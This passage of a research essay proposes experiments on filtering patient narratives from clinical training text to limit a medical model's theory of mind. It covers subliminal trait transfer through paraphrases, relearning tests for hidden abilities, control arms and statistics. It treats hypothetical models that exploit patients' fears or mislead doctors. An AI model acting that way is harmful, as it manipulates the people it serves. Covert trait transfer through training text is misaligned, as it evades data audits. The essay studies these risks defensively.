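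Further editing reduces the remaining cues but doesn't eliminate them. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a language model could still tell male from female patients in MedQA descriptions with an AUC of 0.89 after automatic removal of identifying details. Several methods that also masked or replaced words such as "he" and "wife" lowered the AUC to between 0.72 and 0.74. Part of the remaining signal probably comes from clinical facts such as a pregnancy, which an editor can't remove without damaging the case.

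These results concern race and sex, so they are more relevant to user modelling than to theory of mind. They may also overstate what a filtered model would learn. Adam and colleagues trained their classifiers with patients' race as the label, but a language model trained on redacted notes has no such label. It can learn that certain words occur together, but it needs other text to connect that pattern with race. A general web corpus could easily supply that connection.

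Models use such clues when the clues help them predict something else. In a simulation, Adam and colleagues invented treatment decisions that favoured white patients and trained a model to predict them from the redacted notes. When the gap in treatment rates was 30 percentage points, the model's recommendation rates differed between the groups by nearly 10 points, although it never had access to anyone's race. A clinical model might similarly learn to recognise distrustful patients if distrust helps it predict who will return to hospital.

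### Patterns that a rewriting model leaves

A rewriting model may also pass on traits that no reader can find in its text. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on text the teacher generated, even though the text has nothing to do with that trait. In the original experiments, the teacher was told to love owls and then wrote sequences of numbers. Students trained on those numbers named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often.

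In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested paraphrasing, which is much closer to rewriting case reports. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. They used another model to check the paraphrases and discarded any that changed the meaning. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases. When the teacher had been told it loved dolphins, the copy chose dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal. The effect was 11 points for eagles and not statistically significant for owls. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the effect for dolphins was still 18 points.

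Abilities can pass between models in this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated questions, and removed anything about counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% with a different fine-tuning setup. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same questions, scored 26.6%. A rewriting model with good theory of mind could therefore conceivably pass some of it to a filtered model, although these experiments did not test that.

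In all of these experiments, the teacher and student started as copies of the same model. Early theory treated this as essential, because training on the output of a near-identical network tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that the effect can occur without a shared starting model but is far weaker. In its experiments with number sequences and small Pythia models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model acquired a stronger preference than any control student had, compared with 14% of students whose architecture differed from the teacher's. Among successful students, the median increase was 35.3 points with a shared model and 2.5 points with different architectures.

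Results for larger models vary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers after training on numbers from a Qwen teacher that favored cats, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the instructions at the start of the conversation changed. But Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter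 model.

Ordinary prose may carry traits between different models better than numbers do. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes text datasets that transferred biases between model families such as Gemma and GPT, even after specific mentions of the bias were filtered out. Its own finding is that simple text embeddings, which represent the meaning of words or sentences as lists of numbers, could reveal what the hidden bias was about. An experimenter could search rewritten case reports for unexpected themes in the same way.

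A filtered model that starts from random weights is unlikely to show the strong form of the effect, because it does not start from the same weights as the rewriting model. The risk is greater if a developer has a model rewrite case reports and then fine-tunes a copy of that model on the rewritten reports. Using a rewriting model from another family is an easy precaution.

A more ordinary problem is that the rewriting model processes the motive before deleting it. Mrs K. halved her dose out of fear, and this may influence whether the model writes "took less than prescribed" or "missed doses". Telling it to use the same phrase for every patient would remove the cue, but also a distinction that doctors need.

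### Searching the filtered text

The most direct check is to try to recover what the filter removed. Doctors could label the original reports by whether each patient skipped tablets deliberately or forgot them, and the experimenter would train a probe to predict that label from the filtered version. In an invented example, the probe has an AUC of 0.95 on the original reports, 0.72 on the filtered prose and 0.68 on a bare list of the clinical facts. Most of the surviving information is then in the facts, and better rewriting could lower the AUC only from 0.72 to 0.68.

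Text can retain information even when a probe scores low on it. To demonstrate this, Duong and colleagues built an editor that replaced words such as "he" and "wife" with their opposites. It misled the language model about the sex of 74% of patients, and it ranked as the most private edit on a score that rewards wrong guesses. But its AUC was 0.18, which is as informative as 0.82 because anyone can reverse the guesses. Once the researchers described the rule to the model, the average probability it gave to the correct sex rose from 0.25 to 0.77. The relevant measure is therefore the AUC's distance from 0.5 in either direction.

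The results also depend on the choice of probe. Switching to a different model family changed the result in 124 of Duong and colleagues' 504 comparisons between edited texts. The order reversed in five of them, and in the rest a difference gained or lost statistical significance. An audit should therefore use several probes from different families. It can't rely on people's impressions of whether a text looks clean, because the doctors in Adam and colleagues' study did so poorly.

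People still need to read a random sample of the passages that the filter kept to estimate its miss rate. The share of kept passages that contain narrative can be much lower than the miss rate. Suppose that 50,000 of a million passages contain narrative, and that an audit finds narrative in 1% of the roughly 960,000 passages the filter kept. About 9,600 of the 50,000 narrative passages then survived, which is a miss rate of 19%. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, readers would have to check about 5,700 kept passages and find no narrative in any. They could check fewer by sampling more heavily from passages just below the classifier's threshold, as long as they also include some that the classifier scored far below it.

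Planting test passages in the data takes less work. The experimenter adds, say, 200 invented passages of one type before filtering and counts how many remain afterward. If 30 remain, the filter's miss rate for that type is about 15%, give or take 5 percentage points. Some of the passages should imply a belief without using any words for mental states. Whoever writes the passages should not have seen the classifier's training examples, because passages that resemble those examples may be too easy to catch.

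Training a series of ordinary models with increasing amounts of patient narrative would also help in interpreting the filtered model, because its theory-of-mind score could be converted into an equivalent amount of narrative. Shilov and colleagues used such a series with Spanish to convert a particular loss into the equivalent of 965,000 tokens. If the filter supposedly removed 99% of the narratives but the model scores as if 20% had remained, it must be learning about people from missed passages, other residual cues or the rest of the corpus.

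### Telling an absent ability from a hidden one

A model may fail a theory-of-mind test because it lacks the ability or has it but doesn't use it, perhaps because the question format is unfamiliar. The difference matters for safety, since a user or a later round of fine-tuning could bring out a hidden ability. A relearning test measures how much further training the filtered model needs to regain its lost performance. If it needs only a little, much of the ability was probably there already.

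Shilov and colleagues ran this test on their Wikipedia models, from which they had removed biology. They fine-tuned each one on equal parts biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered model.

| How they removed biology | Biology tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after pretraining | 13 million |
| Dropping biology articles | 85 million |
| Dropping biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million |
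| Gradient masking | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The unlearned model recovered after training on less than a tenth as many, so most of its knowledge had probably survived. The filtered models needed about two thirds as many, which suggests that they had to learn the subject again.

How well filtering prevents relearning depends on the method. For Rathi and Radford's largest models, relearning medicine took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, but only 3 times as many after loss masking and 1.5 times as many after dropping documents. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, and the models still resisted relearning better than those with safeguards added after pretraining.

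O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training in absolute terms. They expect the shortage of good text on dangerous biology to be a bigger obstacle, since the hazardous-knowledge test and its accompanying data cost more than $200,000 to create. Text about people is not scarce, so anyone who wanted to restore a medical model's theory of mind could use novels and internet forums.

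Fast relearning is also harder to interpret for a skill than for facts. A model that already tracks objects well may need only a few hundred stories to learn to track beliefs, even if it had no theory of mind before. We propose comparing the filtered model with an unfiltered model fine-tuned to answer false-belief questions wrongly. This fine-tuning probably hides the ability rather than removing it. If the unfiltered model recovers after 2,000 stories and the filtered model needs 40,000, the filtered model probably lacked most of the ability. If the filtered model needs only 3,000, the test can't rule out that it had the ability all along.

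Fine-tuning on unrelated text provides another check. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not improve, while a safeguard added after pretraining quickly stopped working. An experimenter could fine-tune a filtered medical model on questions about machinery, written in the same format as the theory-of-mind test. If its score on false beliefs then jumps, the earlier low score was due to the format.

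Probing a model's activations can give a misleading picture of what knowledge remains after filtering. Rathi and Radford found that a probe could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but it did worse in the filtered models at separating neurology text from infectious disease text. The filtered models could represent medical text as unfamiliar while containing little medical knowledge. A probe for theory of mind should therefore test whether the model represents what a particular person believes, not just whether a passage is about beliefs, which is much easier to detect.

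Finally, a prompt can restore part of a missing ability without any training, as when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the relevant passages. No safeguard they tested withstood such passages combined with fine-tuning. If a prompt stated that Mrs K.'s daughter thinks Mrs K. is taking every tablet, a filtered model could report the daughter's belief by reading it in the prompt.

The experimenter should give each theory-of-mind test three times: with no help, with the relevant beliefs stated, and with several solved examples on other subjects. If the solved examples restore most of the score, the model probably had much of the ability already. If only the stated beliefs help, the model can use information about minds but can't infer it. Such a model could still exploit a fear that a patient mentions, even though it would fail to notice that she is hiding a painkiller she takes.

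## Separating a specific loss from a general one: a full design with numbers

Anything that damages training will lower a model's clinical and theory-of-mind scores together. If a developer removed no patient stories but stopped training early, the model would be worse at both. Its point on the trade-off plot would lie above and to the right of the origin, just as it would if medicine depended on understanding people. A sloping curve is therefore weak evidence that it does. The experimenter has to work out how much of each loss comes from the missing narratives and how much from a generally weaker model.

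### Removing something else instead

The main remedy is a matched control arm, a model trained on data from which the experimenter has removed, or in which they have rewritten, the same amount of non-narrative text. The processing degrades both models, but the control's training data still includes the patients' stories.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this type on grammar. They trained models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they estimated which sentences had taught the model most about it, then removed the top 60,000 that did not contain the pattern itself. For a control model, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words. Both models started from the same random weights and read the remaining sentences in the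 same order. Removing the chosen sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for every pattern and every set of starting weights. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points.

They also tested each model on the 14 patterns it was not supposed to lose. The median drop from a model trained on everything was 11.4 points on the targeted pattern and 0.3 points on the others. A filter for patient narratives should pass the same check, with a large drop on false beliefs and almost none on arithmetic.

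Choosing the control text is harder in medicine. If the experimenter deletes test results and drug doses from the case reports, the control model loses medical knowledge too, and subtracting its loss understates the damage the filter does. Deleting descriptions of machinery from elsewhere in the corpus leaves the control's case reports intact, so the estimate for the filter includes damage that any editing of the reports would have caused. It is best to run both controls, since the damage from losing narrative probably lies between the two estimates.

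### Adjusting for general ability

A filter may accidentally remove more useful text than its control does, so the experimenter also needs tests that require neither medicine nor theory of mind, such as arithmetic, programming and physics. Rivière, Jones and Trott wrote useful questions for checking whether a model has followed the false-belief stories, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". The questions should be about places, because even the best model they tested usually named the wrong character when asked who had first put the object away.

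Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured general ability by combining dozens of models' scores on 12 standard tests. They rescaled the tests to the same average and spread, then computed the weighted sum that varied most between models. For chat models, this sum accounted for 71% of the variation in scores. Many tests that developers present as measures of safety correlated strongly with it. MT-Bench, which rates how well a model's answers match what people prefer, had a correlation of 0.79 with general ability, higher than the ability tests' average correlation with one another (0.68). A false-belief test could have the same problem, so a lower score might only mean that the model is less able in general.

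An experimenter can't copy that list of tests unchanged. The list includes MedQA, so adjusting for scores on the list would subtract part of the clinical loss from itself. It also includes LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of passages from novels, and a filter that removes stories could lower that score directly.

Shilov and colleagues used a simpler adjustment. To check that their method had removed Spanish and not just produced a weaker model, they compared models at points in training where the models were equally good at English. An experimenter filtering patient narratives could similarly take an earlier checkpoint of the unfiltered model that was only as good at arithmetic and physics as the finished filtered model, and compare the two models' other scores.

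This comparison has a weakness, because models learn different abilities at different times. Rivière, Jones and Trott found that false-belief scores rose only late in pretraining. A model whose training stops early may therefore fall much further short in theory of mind than in medicine, and its point on the plot would look like the result of an excellent filter.

### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented.

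| | Clinical exam (chance 25%) | False-belief test (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 61% | 74% |
| Control arm | 59% | 70% |
| Filtered model | 57% | 62% |

The filtered model's retained fraction is 32/36, or 0.89, on the clinical exam and 12/24, or 0.50, on the false-belief test, so it has lost 11% of its clinical ability and 50% of its theory of mind. Dividing the first loss by the second gives an exchange rate of 0.22, meaning the model lost 0.22 percentage points of clinical ability for each percentage point of theory of mind it lost.

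But the control model also lost 6% of its clinical ability and 17% of its theory of mind, without losing any narrative. Subtracting its losses leaves the specific losses, and their ratio is the specific exchange rate:

$$\frac{11.1 - 5.6}{50.0 - 16.7} = \frac{5.6}{33.3} \approx 0.17.$$

(The numerator is 5.6 before rounding.) The raw figure therefore overstated the clinical loss from removing narratives by about a third. The control arm's losses have a ratio of 0.33, so without a control, an experimenter could draw a plausible trade-off curve from damage that had nothing to do with removing patients' narratives.

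Subtraction assumes that general damage and narrative loss are additive. If general damage instead shrinks every ability by some proportion, the experimenter should divide the filtered model's above-chance score by the control model's. The specific losses are then 1 − 32/34, or 5.9%, and 1 − 12/20, or 40%, which gives an exchange rate of 0.15. The difference from subtraction is small here, but the experimenter should choose the method before seeing the results.

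Researchers can use the specific loss to answer the scientific question of whether medicine needs narrative. A hospital that installs the filtered model gets one that scores 57%, whatever caused the loss. But the cause matters to the model's developer, who could probably repair the general loss with more training or better rewriting.

### How many questions the tests need

With *n* independent questions and a share *p* of correct answers, the 95% margin of error is

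$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Trott and colleagues' false-belief test has 192 passages. At a score of 62%, the margin of error is about 7 points. Dividing that by the 24 points that the unfiltered model scored above chance gives a margin of 0.29 around the retained fraction of 0.5, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.79. This calculation ignores the error in the unfiltered model's score. Shrinking the score's margin to 2 points would take about 2,260 passages.

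The real uncertainty is larger because the passages are 16 versions each of only 12 scenarios. If results on two versions of the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 15ρ. With an invented ρ of 0.1, the margin rises from 7 to 11 points. Writing more versions would help little. At that correlation, even unlimited versions of the 12 scenarios would give only as much precision as 120 independent passages. A 2-point margin would require more than 220 scenarios.

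This is a common problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

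Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. Suppose that the control model alone is right on 14% of the false-belief passages and the filtered model alone is right on 6%. The difference is 8 points, and its margin with 192 independent passages is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.14 + 0.06 - 0.08^2}{192}} \approx 0.062,$$

or 6 points. An experimenter who compared only the two averages would get a margin of 9 points, which is larger than the difference. Pairing works because it cancels out questions that are easy or hard for both models.

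Models can also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated that on a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 points when comparing two models' average scores from one attempt per question. Pairing the models' results by question reduces it to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. The log odds in a false-belief test are calculated directly from the model's probabilities, so they don't vary between attempts.

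The clinical loss in the example is even less certain, because the filtered and control models differ by only 2 points. Suppose the exam has 1,273 questions, as MedQA does, with 7% that only the control model gets right and 5% that only the filtered model gets right. The paired margin of error is then 1.9 points. The specific clinical loss could be anywhere from 0.3% to 10.8%, and the exchange rate anywhere from nearly zero to about a third, even if the theory-of-mind loss were known exactly. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 1,000 questions. By the same formula, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,200.

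### How many models to train

Two models trained on the same data will get different scores if they have different seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random starting weights and the order in which it reads the data. Scores on a single test can vary much more between seeds than averages over many tests. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters using three seeds each. Ordinary models differed by at most 0.5 points in their average score but by 1.6 points on a grammar test. The training method under study seemed to lower the grammar score by 0.3 points with one seed and raise it by 0.9 with another. A false-belief test is just as narrow and could easily be as unstable.

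If scores within one arm have a standard deviation of σ between seeds, detecting a difference of δ 80% of the time takes roughly

$$\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

models per arm. To detect the example's 2-point clinical difference, an experimenter needs about 4 models per arm if σ is 1 point and about 16 if it is 2 points. The formula is slightly optimistic when the answer is a small number.

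Fine-tuning adds its own variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model and found that changing the seed mattered more than any change it tested to the data or training recipe. It estimated that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per arm, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. A pretrained model usually needs some fine-tuning before it can answer exam questions reliably, so the experimenter should fine-tune each one several times and average the scores. This takes little compute compared with pretraining.

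Dai and colleagues gave each pair of models the same starting weights to reduce this noise. This may help less than hoped, because in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, produced almost as much variation in loss as changing both. Filtered and control models are trained on different text, so they will diverge even from the same starting weights.

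Pairing still allows a simple test. If filtering had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to favour either model, and the chance that five pairs all favour the control would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. With four pairs it would be 1 in 16, which misses the usual 5% threshold, so five seeds are a sensible minimum. But training more models can't show whether different questions would have given a different result, as Wang points out, so the analysis has to account for variation across both seeds and questions.

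### Theory of mind needs much larger models than medicine

Rathi and Radford got no usable signal from medical multiple-choice questions in models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters, even when the training data was unfiltered. False-belief tests seem to need much larger models trained on trillions of tokens. In the study by Rivière, Jones and Trott, Pythia models of every size up to 12 billion parameters were still at chance after training on about 300 billion tokens. An OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters did not improve even with 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, near the end of training on 4 to 5 trillion tokens.

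Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on 36 billion tokens, a common choice for that size, needs about 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.9 trillion tokens needs 1.6 × 10²³, or about 400 times as many. Measuring the horizontal axis of the trade-off curve could therefore take hundreds of times more compute than measuring the vertical axis. These results come from two families of models and one set of 12 scenarios, so simpler stories or better training data might reduce the gap.

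### A protocol

The protocol below is a proposal made here, and nobody has run it. It has two stages because of the difference in cost.

The first stage uses models with 1.8 billion parameters, each trained on 36 billion tokens. The corpus combines case reports, doctors' notes, guidelines and textbooks with background text on science, mathematics and programming. It leaves out novels, forums and biographies so that patient stories are the main source of text about people. The experimenter replaces any removed text with neutral text, such as descriptions of machinery, to keep the amount of training equal. Each arm consists of five training runs with different random seeds.

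| Arm | Training text | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Clinical text unchanged | 5 |
| Rewritten | Clinical text rewritten with all narrative kept | 5 |
| Rewritten again | The same text with new seeds | 5 |
| Filtered | Rewritten with 30%, 10%, 3% or 1% of the narrative left | 20 |
| Control from the reports | Rewritten, with as much non-narrative text removed from the reports at each level | 20 |
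| Control from the background | Rewritten, with as much background text removed as the strictest filter removes | 5 |
| Deletion only | Narrative deleted down to 1% without rewriting, and a matched deletion of other text | 10 |
| Known damage | Rewritten with narrative kept, but with one clinical fact in five deleted everywhere in the corpus | 5 |

That makes 75 models. If a graphics processor performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, each model takes about 270 processor-hours and the whole stage about 20,000. Dai and colleagues used 5,700 processor-hours for their much smaller models.

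Before any of this, the experimenter trains one unfiltered pilot model and checks the rewrites and the filtered text for lost facts and residual cues. O'Brien and colleagues decided how long to train in a similar way: they trained their models only until they scored 50% on a hazardous-biology test, and used the remaining compute for filtering experiments. The pilot should score at least 10 points above chance on the clinical exam. At this size it will probably fail the false-belief test, so the experimenter relies on tests of user modelling and on log odds, though the log odds may also show nothing.

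The main clinical outcome is accuracy on questions that require no understanding of a belief or motive. The other clinical questions are plotted separately. In the persuasion tests at this stage, the model picks which of two arguments persuaded more people, because models this small converse badly. The tests of general ability are arithmetic, programming, physics and the questions about object locations.

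The second stage uses 7-billion-parameter models trained on 3.9 trillion tokens. No collection of clinical text is nearly that large, so most of the corpus has to be general web text. This stage therefore compares models trained with and without patient stories, and with and without other text about people. That requires four arms, plus a matched control for the model trained with neither. Training one model per arm would take about 570,000 processor-hours, and five per arm would take 2.8 million. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, the first option would cost $1.1 million and the second $5.7 million. Only these models would be worth testing in conversations with people, and only after doctors had checked that their medical errors would not endanger the participants.

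The experimenter should publish the analysis plan before training the filtered models. The plan names one main comparison, between the strictest filter and its control from the reports. It also specifies whether to subtract the control's losses or divide by its scores, which questions to exclude, and how to resample whole scenarios and whole training runs when calculating uncertainty. Naming a main comparison matters because four removal levels, three groups of clinical questions and three measures of human modelling give 24 comparisons with the control. About one of them would look significant even if filtering had no effect.

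The arm with new seeds is a false-alarm check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model. If the full analysis shows a difference between the two rewritten arms, something is wrong with the analysis.

### Reading the shape of the curve

If clinical loss stays flat, models may be able to learn medicine without patients' stories, or the exam may be too easy, too hard or too short to detect a loss. The arm with known damage tests whether the exam is sensitive enough. If the exam doesn't detect the deletion of a fifth of the clinical facts, it won't detect the loss of narrative either. If theory of mind also stays flat, the filter probably left too much text about people in the corpus.

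Failing to find a loss also doesn't show that there is none. The experimenter should decide in advance the smallest loss that would matter, say 3 points, and call the curve flat only if the whole margin of error lies below it. The invented 2-point loss, with its margin of 1.9, fails this test because the true loss could be as large as 3.9 points. A larger exam might narrow the margin enough to settle the question.

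If clinical ability and theory of mind fall in proportion, medicine may depend on understanding people, but a generally weaker model would produce the same straight line. If the control models also fall on that line and lose as much as the filtered ones, general damage explains the result. If only the filtered models move along it and their arithmetic doesn't get worse, removing the narratives is the likely cause. The line could also appear because the clinical exam contains many questions about beliefs and motives. In that case, it should flatten when the experimenter plots only the clinical questions that require understanding neither.

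If clinical ability holds steady until 3% of the narrative is left and then collapses, the model may need a minimum number of stories. The strictest filter may also have started deleting statements that are both narrative and clinical evidence, such as a patient's account of a delusion. The audit of lost facts should show whether this happened.

Chance can also produce a sudden drop. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, replaced the weights in its last layers with random ones, and continued training it on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of questions. When questions made up 5% of the text, most of the models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. When questions made up 10%, the models split into two groups, one scoring near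 zero and the other scoring at least 25%, the score for guessing. When questions made up more than 20%, all the models scored around 25% or higher. The two groups also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

An experimenter who trains one model per removal level could therefore mistake a gradual change in the probability of success for a sudden drop. If four models in five succeed with 10% of the narrative left and one in five with 3%, a single run at each level has a 64% chance of showing a success followed by a failure. Training extra seeds on either side of the drop and plotting every model separately would reveal the two groups, which an average would hide.

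If clinical ability rises, patient stories may have interfered with a small model's learning of medicine. Alternatively, the rewritten prose might be easier to learn from, or the replacement text might have taught the model something useful. Comparing the filtered model with the rewritten arm tests whether easier prose explains the gain, and using only neutral replacement text largely prevents that text from contributing to it.

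A real gain might also disappear in larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared training on web text before and after quality filtering. With enough training, a 1-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss using the unfiltered text. But a 15-million-parameter model did better with most of the filtered versions, and longer training on the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to close the gap. A clinical gain in the first stage would therefore need confirmation in the second.

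### Why one exchange rate is not enough

A single exchange rate describes a straight line through the origin, but the real curve is probably bent. The table shows an invented curve, with the third row matching the earlier example. The last column divides the extra clinical loss at each step by the extra reduction in theory of mind.

| Narrative left | Specific reduction in theory of mind | Specific clinical loss | Overall rate | Rate for this step |
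|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 20% | 1.5% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 3% | 33% | 5.6% | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 40% | 14.0% | 0.35 | 1.20 |

The last step removes another 7% of theory of mind and 8.4% of clinical ability, but applying the figure of 0.17 would give a clinical loss of only about 1.2%. For the first step, the same figure would give more than three times the actual clinical loss. Developers choose how much further to filter, so they need the rate for each step and its margin of error. That margin will be wide because each step's rate depends on small differences between several uncertain scores.

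Even a perfectly measured curve isn't enough to decide which point to choose, because exam scores and false-belief scores don't measure harm. A model that scores 62% on false-belief stories about wine may be just as able to mislead a doctor as one that scores 74%. The two risks may also fall on different people. A missed diagnosis harms one patient now, while the benefit of a less manipulative system might go mostly to people who never use it.

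A developer could avoid deciding how much clinical ability to trade for each reduction in the ability to model people. Before the experiment, they would ask doctors and patients how much clinical loss is acceptable, and then choose the most heavily filtered model within that limit. With a limit of 2%, that would be the model trained with 10% of the patient narratives left. With a limit of 6%, it would be the one with 3% left. Choosing the limit is still a value judgement, but people can debate it in terms of how much clinical ability they are willing to give up.
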